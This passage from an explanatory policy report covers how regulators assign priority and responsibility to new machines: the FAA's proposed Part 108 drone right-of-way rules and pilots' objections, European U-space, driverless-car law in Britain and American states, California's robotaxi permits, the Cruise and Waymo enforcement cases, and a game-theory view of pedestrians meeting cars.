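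Most of those operators rely on ADS-B Out, which many crewed aircraft already carry. It broadcasts an aircraft's position, altitude and speed at least once a second. A drone operator with a receiver, known as ADS-B In, can pick up the signal from miles away and steer clear, but the receiver cannot detect aircraft that are not broadcasting.

### What the FAA proposed

On 7 August 2025 the FAA published a draft of Part 108, which would let operators fly BVLOS without a waiver for each kind of flight. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, drones could weigh up to 1,320 pounds loaded, about 24 times the Part 107 limit, and would operate from designated sites closed to the public, flying at or below 400 feet. They could deliver packages, spray crops, survey land or help the emergency services. They could pass over people, though not over concerts, sports events or crowded parks.

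Operators would need FAA approval for each area where they flew. Smaller operations would need a permit, and larger or riskier ones a certificate, which involves a more thorough review. A certified company would appoint a supervisor to oversee safety and assign flight coordinators who could step in during a flight. Neither role would require a pilot's licence. Specialised, FAA-approved data companies could help keep drones apart.

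The most disputed part of the draft concerns crewed aircraft. It would reverse the order set by Part 107 by giving these drones what the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), a later notice on the same proposal, calls "presumptive right-of-way". A crewed aircraft would have to give way to a drone unless at least one of four exceptions applied:

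- The aircraft was broadcasting its position through ADS-B Out or an approved electronic conspicuity device, a simpler transmitter that makes it detectable by other aircraft.
- It was in Class B or Class C airspace, the controlled airspace around the busiest and the next busiest airports.
- It was taking off from or landing at an airport or heliport.
- It was over a Category 5 area, the most densely populated of five classes. These are mostly the centres of large cities.

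In Class B and C airspace and over Category 5 areas, the FAA would require drones to be able to detect other aircraft, including those that do not broadcast their position. Elsewhere, drones would need to detect only aircraft that broadcast it.

### One crop-sprayer, four encounters

Suppose a drone is surveying land at 200 feet under Part 108, and a crop-spraying plane is about to cross its path.

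| Where the plane is | Broadcasting? | Who gives way | Must the drone be able to detect silent aircraft there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over open farmland | No | The plane | No |
| Over open farmland | Yes | The drone | No |
| Leaving a small rural airfield | No | The drone | No |
| Over a big city's centre | No | The drone | Yes |

In the first encounter, the pilot must give way to a drone that is very hard to see. The National Agricultural Aviation Association (NAAA) represents crop-spraying businesses. Its *Comments on the Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2025) report that spray planes average 38 feet above the ground while working, but may climb as high as 1,000 feet to turn between passes. The plane in this example would therefore pass through the drone's altitude repeatedly.

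In 2016 the FAA told pilots that an average person needs 12.5 seconds to react to a possible collision. A spray plane typically works at about 145 miles an hour and covers half a mile in that time, so its pilot would have to notice even a hovering drone from half a mile away. Researchers at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University modelled the problem in 2017. According to NAAA, they estimated that a pilot at this speed has a less than 10 per cent chance of spotting a large drone in time, and a close to zero chance of spotting a small one. These results come from a model, not real encounters, but they are consistent with the FAA's warning about reaction times.

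The pilot could not detect the drone electronically either. Federal rules generally forbid drones to use ADS-B Out because signals from so many drones could overload the frequencies. Drones broadcast a separate signal called Remote ID, but the FAA designed it to help police find a drone's operator, and GAO reports that its range varies greatly from one beacon to another. The drone would at least have to carry anti-collision lights, which the sprayers had been requesting for 12 years. Because neither side can reliably detect the other in this encounter, the priority rule would do little to prevent a crash and would mainly affect who was blamed afterwards.

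A pilot who switches on a transmitter regains priority. The drone must then stay a safe distance away if it passes over, under or ahead of the plane. According to NAAA's *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025), the draft would let a pilot who carries ADS-B Out only to keep priority legally turn it off, but the pilot would have to yield while it was off. If the transmitter broke down, the pilot would lose priority without knowing it. The association suggested an audible alarm to warn of this in its second set of comments, *Comments on the Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026), because the best place for the device might be outside the pilot's line of sight.

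For the drone to yield, it must also receive the signal. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association noted that the draft does not explicitly require the drone itself to carry a receiver (AOPA, 2025). Some operators might prefer to relay data from ground stations. But the simpler transmitters in the draft would reach other aircraft but not ground stations, so a pilot could switch one on, gain priority, and remain undetected by the drone that was supposed to yield.

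In the third encounter the plane is silent but has just left a rural airfield, so the drone must give way. The draft does not define where a departure ends, so the pilot would lose priority at some unmarked point on the way to the field. AOPA also asked whether private airfields count, and what happens to the many pilots who take off from places that are not airports. Outside Class B and C airspace and the densest cities, the drone would have to give way to a silent plane that it was not required to be able to detect. A careful operator could deal with this by keeping well away from airfields.

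Spray planes sometimes work over towns because they also treat millions of acres a year for mosquitoes. Over a Category 5 area, even a plane that isn't broadcasting its position has priority, and the drone must be able to detect it. This is the most protective of the four arrangements, but the categories depend on how many people live or work below, and AOPA objected that a pilot could cross from one to another without realising it. It also questioned why the number of people on the ground should decide which aircraft has priority. One possible answer is that wreckage does more harm over a city. That is a reason to require better detection there, but it does not explain why a pilot who isn't broadcasting should have to yield over a village.

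The FAA proposed "shielded areas" within 50 feet of power lines, railway tracks, bridges and pipelines, where a drone with the infrastructure owner's permission would not have to yield to any other aircraft. The draft describes these as places where no crewed aircraft are expected, but a study that NAAA cites found that crop-sprayers regularly pass within 25 feet of power lines. It estimated that their average path out of a field clears the line by only three to six feet. The FAA thought the owner of the line would be best placed to know what was flying nearby, but a power company is unlikely to know which farmer has booked a sprayer that morning.

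The draft's rules also conflict when a drone meets a broadcasting plane beside a power line. Under one section, a drone in a shielded area does not have to yield. The proposed change to section 91.113 gives the drone no priority over a broadcasting plane and makes no exception for shielded areas. NAAA read the two sections to mean that neither aircraft would have to give way.

### Why make the silent pilot yield?

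Congress ordered the FAA to make BVLOS flights routine, but a drone cannot yield to an aircraft that it cannot detect. The FAA says it considered requiring every crewed aircraft below 500 feet to carry ADS-B Out, but decided against it because of the cost and burden. It required drones to carry sensors that detect aircraft that aren't broadcasting only where it thought the risk of collision was highest. Giving priority to aircraft that broadcast their position gave pilots a reason to buy a transmitter without forcing them to. Aviation Week's *Viewpoint*, an opinion piece that supported an earlier version of the idea, argued that encouraging pilots to broadcast would make low-altitude flying safer for everyone and let drones do useful work.

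Drone operators have a reasonable case against sensors. Those GAO interviewed generally considered ADS-B In the most effective way to detect aircraft that broadcast their position. Cameras can confuse a plane with a bird, and clouds can block their view. Microphones pick up wind and traffic. Ground radar works at night but has a short range and is hard to move, which ties the drone to one area. Equipment carried on the drone also adds weight, and a heavier drone does more damage if it hits something. Still, the FAA had approved at least one operator to use each of these technologies, so they can work in some settings.

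The pilots' groups replied that the FAA had given the duty to yield to the wrong aircraft. AOPA, which represents 300,000 people who own or fly aircraft, some of whom also fly drones, does not oppose BVLOS flights but wants right of way to keep depending on manoeuvrability. Many drones can stop in mid-air or change direction sharply, while airplanes cannot. The Experimental Aircraft Association, quoted by General Aviation News (2025), said a balloon might be unable to avoid a drone "even with plenty of warning". Everyone must give way to balloons under the present rules, but under Part 108 a balloon in open country that was not broadcasting its position would have to give way to a drone.

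AOPA estimates that at least 17,000 crewed aircraft in the United States cannot carry a standard ADS-B Out transmitter because they have no electrical system. Other pilots could fit one but do not want to, because anyone with a receiver could track them. Hills also block the signal at low altitude. The FAA hoped that a cheap portable device would solve most of these problems, and many pilots would welcome one. But in February 2026 NAAA knew of no device on sale in the United States that met the proposed standard. It thought a version of one sold abroad could be ready about six months after the FAA approved a standard. If Part 108 took effect first, pilots without ADS-B Out would lose priority until they could buy the portable device.

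The FAA has a worrying precedent in its earlier standard for a simpler transmitter, the Traffic Awareness Beacon System, which was meant for aircraft exempt from ADS-B Out. According to GAO, no manufacturer has produced one, partly because of the cost of developing it. Portable units also have technical limits. Government tests in 2024 found that the signal weakened depending on where in the cockpit a pilot mounted the unit, which way it pointed and how the aircraft was built.

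Much of the argument depends on how many aircraft fly at low altitude without broadcasting their position. The proposal drew on a 2022 report by an advisory committee, which thought crewed aircraft rarely flew near obstacles. NAAA objected that the committee had counted aircraft with radar, which misses most flights below 500 feet, and with ADS-B signals, which only about a tenth of spraying planes were sending at the time. This method will find few silent aircraft however many there are. Using flight logs and an industry survey, NAAA estimates that sprayers fly 24.4 million miles a year over cropland alone, at an average height of 38 feet. Drone companies led the committee, and several pilots' groups on it refused to endorse the report.

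The committee wanted aircraft without transmitters to yield to drones. The FAA told GAO that this plan did not account for the limits of low-flying aircraft that have no ADS-B, or of police and military aircraft that may fly with it switched off. The draft of Part 108 protects such aircraft near airports and over dense cities, but it follows the committee's approach in open country, where the same problem remains.

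The pilots' strongest argument is about the first encounter, over open farmland. If the drone cannot detect the plane and the pilot cannot see the drone, requiring the pilot to yield does not make either of them safer. The FAA's approach makes much more sense where pilots can easily broadcast their position, because a drone that can manoeuvre then has the information it needs to avoid them. AOPA would still let a drone keep priority while hovering at an inspection site, provided it was highly visible, since a passing plane could more easily go around it.

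Who should pay is also disputed. AOPA thinks the newcomer should, and notes that pilots contribute to a federal aviation fund through taxes and fees, while drone operators have not had to. It also suggested subsidising the portable devices, as the FAA did with rebates before it made ADS-B Out compulsory in much controlled airspace in 2020. A subsidy would reduce the cost but would not solve the problems of hills, breakdowns or privacy. Part 108 would make the existing users of the airspace pay for the warning, unlike the 1865 law, in which Parliament made the engine's owner pay for the man with the red flag.

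### Three thousand comments

The FAA received about 3,100 comments by October 2025, and more than half touched on priority. Ten organisations, including groups for balloonists, parachutists and aerial firefighters, signed a joint objection published by AOPA (2025). The main union for airline pilots also objected, according to Flying's *Pilots Express Concerns With Part 108 Drone Proposal*.

Several of the alternatives would be much simpler than the draft. The National Business Aviation Association, in NBAA (2025), suggested making every aircraft electronically detectable and having drones yield to all other aircraft below 500 feet. This would give drone companies the transmitters they want and pilots the priority they want, but it would also force the pilots who least want a transmitter to carry one. AOPA and the crop-sprayers wanted drones to detect every aircraft, broadcasting or not, in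 all airspace. Some commenters disagreed and saw compulsory transmitters on low-flying crewed aircraft as the only workable protection.

On 28 January 2026 the FAA reopened the comment period for 14 days and asked seven questions, all about equipment. It asked which devices existed, how soon others could be on sale, whether they could keep a pilot anonymous, and what might go wrong if devices had to warn of their own failure. It did not ask who should give way. This suggests that the agency was still trying to make a broadcast-based rule workable rather than reconsidering whether to have one, although it also promised to consider the earlier comments.

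### Detectable by law in Europe

The European Union also expects crewed aircraft to make themselves detectable to drones, but in a different way. Its U-space rules, which have applied since January 2023, let national authorities designate areas where drone operators must use digital traffic services. Before each flight, an operator needs authorisation from a service provider, which checks the plan against other drone flights. During the flight, the provider sends the operator information about nearby traffic, which the operator must act on to avoid a collision.

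Where a designated area lies outside air traffic control, crewed aircraft inside it must continuously make their position available to the service providers, using ADS-B Out, a low-power radio device or an approved mobile network service. Aircraft in Europe must therefore broadcast to enter such an area, while under Part 108 in America they would need to broadcast only to have priority over drones. A crop-sprayer that did not broadcast could still fly in America, but would have to give way to drones its pilot probably could not see.

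The European rule is harsher on the individual pilot but easier to apply, because everyone in the area is supposed to be visible to the service. It affects only the places a government has chosen, whereas Part 108 would change the order of priority over most of the country at once, including farmland where there may be no drones on most days. Neither system deals well with an aircraft whose transmitter has failed.

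In the long run, the FAA wants a system closer to the European model. All airspace users, including drones, would share their positions electronically, with the first parts of the system working by about 2035. ADS-B would be overloaded if a million drones used it, so the plan depends on a new technology for two-way communication between drones and other aircraft. GAO found that the FAA had not settled who would develop this technology, or by when. GAO recommended that the FAA set out clear roles and technical milestones, and the Department of Transportation agreed.

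Congress gave the FAA 16 months from publication of the draft to issue a final rule, setting a deadline of 7 December 2026. The rule went to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July. *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that it was still there on the morning of 8 December. The drone industry's trade association called for immediate publication because companies had built their plans around the date. AOPA had asked the FAA to publish a revised draft for comment first. Until a final rule takes effect, operators still need permission to fly drones beyond visual line of sight, and small drones under Part 107 must yield to every crop-spraying aircraft, whether or not it is broadcasting its position.

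## Driverless cars: who permits them, who answers for them and who can remove them

Traffic laws place the duty to yield on a driver, which a driverless car does not have. They set out when drivers must stop, signal and give way, and police and courts deal with those who fail to. Vellinga (2019), in *Automated driving and its challenges to international traffic law*, calls the driver the central concept of the Geneva Convention of 1949 and the Vienna Convention of 1968, two treaties on which many national traffic laws rest. Both require every moving vehicle to have a driver. In the Vienna text published by Overheid.nl (2022), giving way means not moving forward if that might force other drivers to brake or swerve abruptly. Software can follow that rule, but it cannot be fined or imprisoned for breaking it.

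Lawyers disagreed about whether driverless cars broke the treaties. *New Technologies and Old Treaties* sets out the strictest reading, under which only a human who can steer, brake and accelerate counts as a driver. The British government thought both treaties were already flexible enough.

### Who counts as the driver?

Parties to the Vienna Convention settled the argument with an amendment, Article 34 bis, which took effect on 14 July 2022. It treats the requirement for a driver as met while the vehicle is using an automated driving system (the hardware and software that drives it) that complies with national rules on equipment and operation. According to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34 BIS* (2021), this applies only within the country whose rules the system meets. Permission for a car to drive itself in Germany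 therefore does not allow it to do so in France.

The amendment makes it easier to allow driverless cars on the road but does not make anyone responsible for the driving. The Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Proposal of Amendment to Article 1* (2021) says that each country can decide how to ensure that someone still fulfils a driver's duties. The amendment does not bind the United States, which is a party only to the 1949 treaty.

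Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the Secretary of State may authorise a vehicle that can drive itself safely and legally, at least in some places and conditions. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the company that made it or developed its software, which has general responsibility for keeping it to that standard. If the car can travel with nobody ready to take over, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey and respond to problems.

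If a car authorised under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* runs a red light while driving itself, the person in the driving seat, called the "user-in-charge", commits no driving offence. The company is not convicted as a driver either, but the Secretary of State can suspend or withdraw the authorisation after a single traffic infraction. The user's immunity ends if the car has signalled the user to take over and the time allowed has run out. It does not cover unpaid tolls or a badly parked car that the user has left.

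The Act keeps its heaviest penalties for people who avoid or mislead the regulator. Anyone who uses a car on the road with no driver, no authorised system and no licensed oversight can get two years in prison, or life if the car kills someone. A company commits a crime if it gives false safety information or withholds information it had to provide, and the manager responsible may also be guilty. Under a separate Act of 2018, the insurer of a self-driving car normally compensates the victim first and can then claim the money back from whoever was at fault.

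American states have mostly rewritten the definition of a driver. In 2017 Texas made the owner of the automated driving system the "operator" for the purposes of traffic law, whether or not the owner was in the car. In 2019 Florida made the system itself the operator.

| Rule | Who answers for the driving | Who can face prosecution |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention, Article 34 bis | Each country decides | Each country decides |
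| UK, person in the driving seat | The authorised company | The company, over safety information; the person, over parking, tolls or failing to take over |
| UK, nobody ready to drive | The authorised company and the licensed operator | Either company, over safety information; anyone who runs the car without authorisation or oversight |
| Texas, 2017 law | The owner of the system | The owner, for traffic offences |
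| Florida, 2019 law | The system | Unclear, because the system is not a person |

Florida's rule makes driverless cars legal but does not specify who pays their traffic tickets. In both states, an injured person can still sue the company for carelessness or for selling a defective product, much as Nichols had to show carelessness in the threshing engine case.

Criminal blame is harder to place. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, but they charged Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver behind the wheel. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors would have had no obvious person to charge if the driving seat had been empty.

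Some countries still give a particular person responsibility for a driverless car. Boening and Canny (2021), writing in Germany, thought the driver-centred principle was starting to lose relevance. A German law of the same year lets cars drive themselves in approved areas but requires a "technical supervisor" who can switch the system off remotely. The car's registered keeper remains liable for damage. In Japan, prefectural public safety commissions have issued permits since 2023 and must consult the local mayor first. In China, the city of Shenzhen decided in 2022 that the owner or manager of a car with nobody driving answers for its traffic violations, and can try to recover crash costs from the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash.

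### Two state permits in California

A company that wants to run driverless taxis, or robotaxis, in California needs permission from two state agencies but not from any city. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a car may drive itself on public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which also licenses limousine services, decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them. CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs* describes four kinds of permit, each of which requires a matching DMV permit.

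| Who is in the car | DMV permit | CPUC permit | Fares allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver, with passengers | Testing with a driver | Drivered pilot | No |
| Passengers only | Driverless testing | Driverless pilot | No |
| Safety driver, with passengers | Deployment | Drivered deployment | Yes |
| Passengers only | Deployment | Driverless deployment | Yes |

In February 2022 the CPUC gave Cruise, which belonged mainly to General Motors, and Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, the first permits to charge for rides with a safety driver. According to Inside Global Tech's *CPUC issues its first autonomous vehicle drivered deployment permits* (2022), Cruise could run only between ten at night and six in the morning, on selected San Francisco streets, at up to 30 miles an hour. Waymo could run at any hour and at up to 65 miles an hour in parts of San Francisco and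 San Mateo counties. Neither could operate in heavy fog or rain. In June the CPUC gave Cruise the first permit for paid rides without a safety driver.

Cruise's permitted hours almost matched those that Sir George Grey had imposed on English traction engines in the 1860s. In both cases the authorities allowed the machines on the road when the fewest people or horses were about.

The DMV tightened its own stages in April 2026. A company must now test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply for commercial deployment. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) puts the requirement at 50,000 miles of testing in each phase for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks. The company must also submit a "safety case", a structured argument, with evidence, that its vehicles and operations are safe.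 Covington's *California’s new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026) notes that the CPUC's separate requirements for robotaxis did not change.

The 50,000 test miles that California requires at each phase can reveal that a system is unsafe, but they are too few to show that it is safe. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it was no deadlier than human drivers. That is 5,500 times California's requirement, so the regulator has to rely mainly on the safety case.

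### The people on the other end of the line

Every robotaxi in California has some human support. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators, explains that the rules recognise two kinds of remote operator. A remote driver steers or brakes the car in real time. A remote assistant gives the system information, advice or a new goal when it cannot manage a situation, but does not drive the car. For example, an assistant might tell a car that has stopped at a half-closed street to take another route.

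Both need training and a driving licence, and both must be able to immobilise the car. A foreign licence is enough, so the staff can work outside the United States. The DMV limits working hours for remote drivers of heavy trucks but not for those of robotaxis, although a California taxi driver may not drive for more than 12 hours in 24. In Washington, DC, a revised bill would let a city department limit remote operators' hours and set how many cars each may handle, according to Rogers (2026), in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*.

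The ratio of cars to the people who help them matters most when many cars need help at once. The man who walked ahead of a traction engine had only one engine to watch. On 20 December 2025, a power failure put out San Francisco's traffic lights, and Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. According to the California State Assembly, city dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call stayed on hold for 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive himself and demanded that the company clear its cars off the streets. He could not withdraw Waymo's permits because the city had not issued them.

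### San Francisco and the vote of August 2023

By then, San Francisco had been asking the state for more caution for almost three years. In January 2023 its county transportation authority asked the CPUC to reject Waymo's request to operate commercially throughout the city. It cited emergency calls about robotaxis that drove erratically or stopped in traffic lanes for anywhere from several light cycles to hours. Most reports came late at night. The authority reasoned that it was hearing about only a fraction of the stops, because few people were out at that time and many would not think to call 9-1-1.

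The authority also pointed out that the incidents clustered downtown, on bus and bicycle routes, and on the 12 per cent of streets that account for more than 68 per cent of the city's severe and fatal crashes. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because robotaxis go where their passengers go, and any busy taxi fleet might have produced the same pattern. The clustering does show that stalled cars held up buses, which cannot easily take another street.

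On 10 August the commission heard more than six hours of public comment. City officials and taxi drivers spoke against the companies, and some disabled residents spoke in favour of cars that would never refuse them a ride. The commissioners voted three to one to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides across the city at any hour. Genevieve Shiroma dissented because she wanted more information first. John Reynolds, a former Cruise lawyer, voted in favour. He conceded that the commission did not yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers, but said he believed the cars could make roads safer.

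The split in responsibilities between the agencies worked against San Francisco. The city was complaining mainly on behalf of people outside the cars, but the CPUC held the vote, and its permits deal chiefly with passenger safety and service. The DMV was responsible for how the cars behaved on the road.

The night after the vote, about ten Cruise cars stalled together in North Beach. A week after it, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. At the time, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, which would have taken every driverless Cruise car off the road, so it asked the company to halve its fleet voluntarily. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 cars by day and 150 by night.

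### What Cruise told the regulators

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in downtown San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The driver fled. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled towards the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

Engineers later found that the system had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Moving out of traffic is sensible after a minor side impact, but a human driver who had just run someone over would almost certainly have got out to look.

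Cruise representatives met the DMV the next day and played a video. The department said the footage ended when the car first stopped, and that the company did not mention the dragging. Cruise maintained that it had played the whole recording. The law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded in January 2024 that staff had intended to show all of it, but a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing the end. The firm also found that senior staff already knew about the dragging and had decided to rely on the video instead of describing what happened. The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another agency and did not receive the full video until 13 October.

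On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The CPUC also suspended Cruise's permits, and its *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* still lists one as suspended. Cruise could have kept running with safety drivers but chose to stop its whole fleet.

It is hard to say what the DMV would have done about the crash alone, since another driver had started it and Cruise soon issued a software fix for 950 cars. An earlier case suggests that a candid company could recover. In October 2021 a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a sign after a rounding error shut its system down, and the DMV took away the company's driverless permit. Federal regulators accepted that Pony.ai had promptly corrected the code, and according to the California State Assembly's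 briefing, the company was allowed back on the road with a safety driver by late 2022. The comparison is limited because the Pony.ai crash did not leave a person under the car.

Cruise paid the CPUC $112,500 and federal safety regulators $1.5 million. In November 2024 it admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to a criminal fine of $500,000. These penalties total about $2.1 million, while General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on the business. Losing its driverless permits cost Cruise far more than the penalties. It never got them back, and by the end of 2024 General Motors had decided to stop funding the robotaxi service.

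Under the British Act, those responsible for misleading a regulator about safety can be imprisoned for up to five years. The maximum rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. The longer term would not have applied to the San Francisco case, because the woman was hurt before anyone briefed the regulators. It might have applied if another Cruise car had later dragged someone.

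### Do driverless cars crash less?

The companies' best argument for access is that their cars hurt fewer people than human drivers do. The California State Assembly's briefing cites 927 crashes reported to federal regulators in twelve months, and 218 crashes with injuries and two deaths since 2021. These counts cannot settle the question, because they include crashes that other drivers caused and do not account for the distance driven.

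The most detailed comparisons come from Waymo. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers every mile the company's cars drove without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. It compares the crashes that Waymo had to report with police records of crashes by human drivers in the same areas. Police never hear about many minor crashes by human drivers, so the researchers adjusted the human injury rate upward.

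Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82 per cent fewer that injured cyclists, and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions. They also had 85 per cent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or a death, but there were so few of these that the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 39 to 99 per cent.

Insurance claims support a similar conclusion. Researchers at Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with a human benchmark built from more than 500,000 claims. Waymo had nine property damage claims instead of the roughly 78 expected for human drivers, and two bodily injury claims instead of about 26. The reductions were still 86 and 90 per cent when compared with newer human-driven cars with modern safety equipment, which answers the common objection that the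 ordinary benchmark includes many old cars.

Waymo employees wrote the first study and helped write the second, and the company paid for their work. That is a reason to want outside researchers to replicate the results, which they can do partly because Waymo publishes much of the crash data. An error in the benchmark could change the percentages, but only a very large error could account for an entire reduction of 80 or 90 per cent.

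The studies' limited coverage is a bigger problem. Roughly 1.2 Americans die in traffic per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would have caused fewer than one death over the distance in the 2025 study, which therefore provides almost no evidence about fatal crashes. It also excludes freeways. A robotaxi that blocks a bus for twenty minutes without touching anyone does not count as a crash, so the figures do not capture San Francisco's main complaint.

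One company's safety record also cannot show that another company's cars are safe. In September 2023 Cruise was publicising research it had sponsored, in which its cars had 65 per cent fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers. Within days, one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. One terrible crash does not refute the collision rate, but nobody could have learned from that rate that the car might fail in this way.

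In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee was unconvinced that results from American cities would carry over to London's streets. The committee heard from Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when the robotaxis arrived and questioned the companies' safety claims. Its doubt seems fair for a new city's first months with driverless cars, but less fair as a reason to discount the American evidence permanently.

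### Barred from the freeway

Since April 2026 the California DMV has been able to impose limits on a driverless car company without fully suspending it. It can cut the company's fleet, hours, speed or area, or require it to put a human back in the car. On 11 November 2026 it used this power to bar Waymo from every freeway in California. Three of the company's cars had driven into an active construction zone on a closed stretch of US Route 101, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026). The department called Waymo's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety".

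Nobody was hurt, and Waymo said there had been no collisions. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that the DMV had already imposed a restriction after similar incidents on 18 May, and that the incidents continued despite Waymo's corrections. In June Waymo had also recalled thousands of cars for a software change meant to keep them out of construction zones, after federal regulators counted 13 such cases in Phoenix and San Francisco in April and May. The ban remains in place until Waymo can show that a fix works.

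California's order applied only in that state, but Waymo chose to stop freeway rides elsewhere too. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five affected areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo's cars kept running on ordinary streets, so the DMV had closed one kind of road without ending the service, an option it did not have with Cruise in August 2023.

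### Cities, states and Congress

The freeway ban encouraged cities that want such powers. Within a week, transport officials in San Diego were calling for more local control, citing the ban and an incident at a trolley station (Murga, 2026, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*). Officials in San Francisco had taken their complaints to Washington in July, after robotaxis added to traffic jams on Independence Day (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*).

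Elsewhere, driverless companies have not yet got in, or face strict terms:

- **New York:** State law has long required a driver to keep a hand on the wheel. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing commercial robotaxis outside New York City, then withdrew the plan in February 2026.
- **Boston:** City councillors proposed in 2025 to require a human safety operator in every self-driving car.
- **Washington, DC:** The November 2026 version of the council's bill would admit robotaxis but cap each company at 200 vehicles. Rogers reports that it would also set a deadline for wheelchair-accessible cars and give ride-hail drivers the right to organise.

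Driverless car companies would prefer one national rule, for much the same reason that delivery robot companies prefer one state rule. In the United States, the federal government has traditionally regulated vehicle design, while the states have licensed drivers and regulated their conduct. An automated driving system is both equipment and driver, so each level of government has a plausible claim to regulate it. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have barred states from regulating the design or performance of these systems. The Senate never passed it, and House members revived it under the same name in 2026.

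Preemption on those terms could put California's freeway order in doubt, since the state was judging how well the software performed. A national standard with real enforcement might justify a state's loss of the power to remove dangerous cars, but without one the state would get nothing in return. In October, *Tuesday's Headlines Do the Robot* (Aued, 2026) still described cities and states as filling a void left by the federal government.

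In July Representative Kevin Mullin, whose district lies just south of San Francisco, introduced a bill to set national standards for how driverless cars behave around emergency crews. Unlike some other federal proposals, it would not take power away from cities. San Francisco's leaders support the bill, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

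London already has some of the local control over driverless cars that San Francisco wanted. The British government issues permits for driverless passenger services, but it cannot issue one for London without the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. Testing does not require that consent. The London Assembly Transport Committee wants the government to let Transport for London issue the permits itself. In October, the committee complained that the authority had not yet said how it would decide whether to consent.

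So far it has had little to decide. The permit scheme opened on 15 May 2026, and by early September no company in London had completed even the first stage, according to Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*. Uber and the British company Wayve instead began carrying paying passengers on 3 September under ordinary minicab rules. Those rules require a licensed driver in the seat, who must be ready to take over and is legally responsible for the whole journey, even while the software drives.

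## How people and machines settle who goes first when they meet

In 1925, Los Angeles let pedestrians stop cars at some crosswalks by raising a hand, but hardly anyone did, because nobody expected the drivers to stop. Even when a rule gives someone priority, people who meet on a street mostly act on what they expect each other to do. They judge this from speed and direction, where a driver is looking, and sometimes a nod or a wave.

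How a car moves strongly affects whether pedestrians cross in front of it. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) compares real pedestrians with simulated ones. Both were more willing to cross the longer a car would take to reach them. For the same arrival time, they were generally more willing to cross in front of a faster car. People may be judging by distance, since a car three seconds away is 88 feet off at 20 miles an hour and 176 feet off at 40. Pedestrians also set off sooner when a car braked early and stopped well short of the crosswalk, so they can tell from braking alone that a car is giving way.

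A driverless car still brakes, but it has no driver to nod or wave. When Waymo began offering rides in San Antonio in March 2026, the city's *Driverless Cars Have Come to San Antonio* (2026) advised residents on sharing the road with cars that have no driver to make eye contact with.

### The crossing game

Game theorists call this kind of meeting "chicken", after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Suppose a car is approaching a crosswalk without signals as a pedestrian reaches the curb. Each can go or wait. Either one loses 1 by waiting, 1,000 in a collision and nothing by going first. The numbers are illustrative, and the car's 1,000 stands for damages, delay and blame. In each cell, the pedestrian's loss comes first.

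| | Car goes | Car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | 1,000 / 1,000 | 0 / 1 |
| Pedestrian waits | 1 / 0 | 1 / 1 |

When a pedestrian meets a car, two outcomes are stable, meaning that neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. Either the pedestrian crosses and the car stops, or the pedestrian waits and the car goes. The law, local habit or a driver's reputation for recklessness can each favour one of these outcomes.

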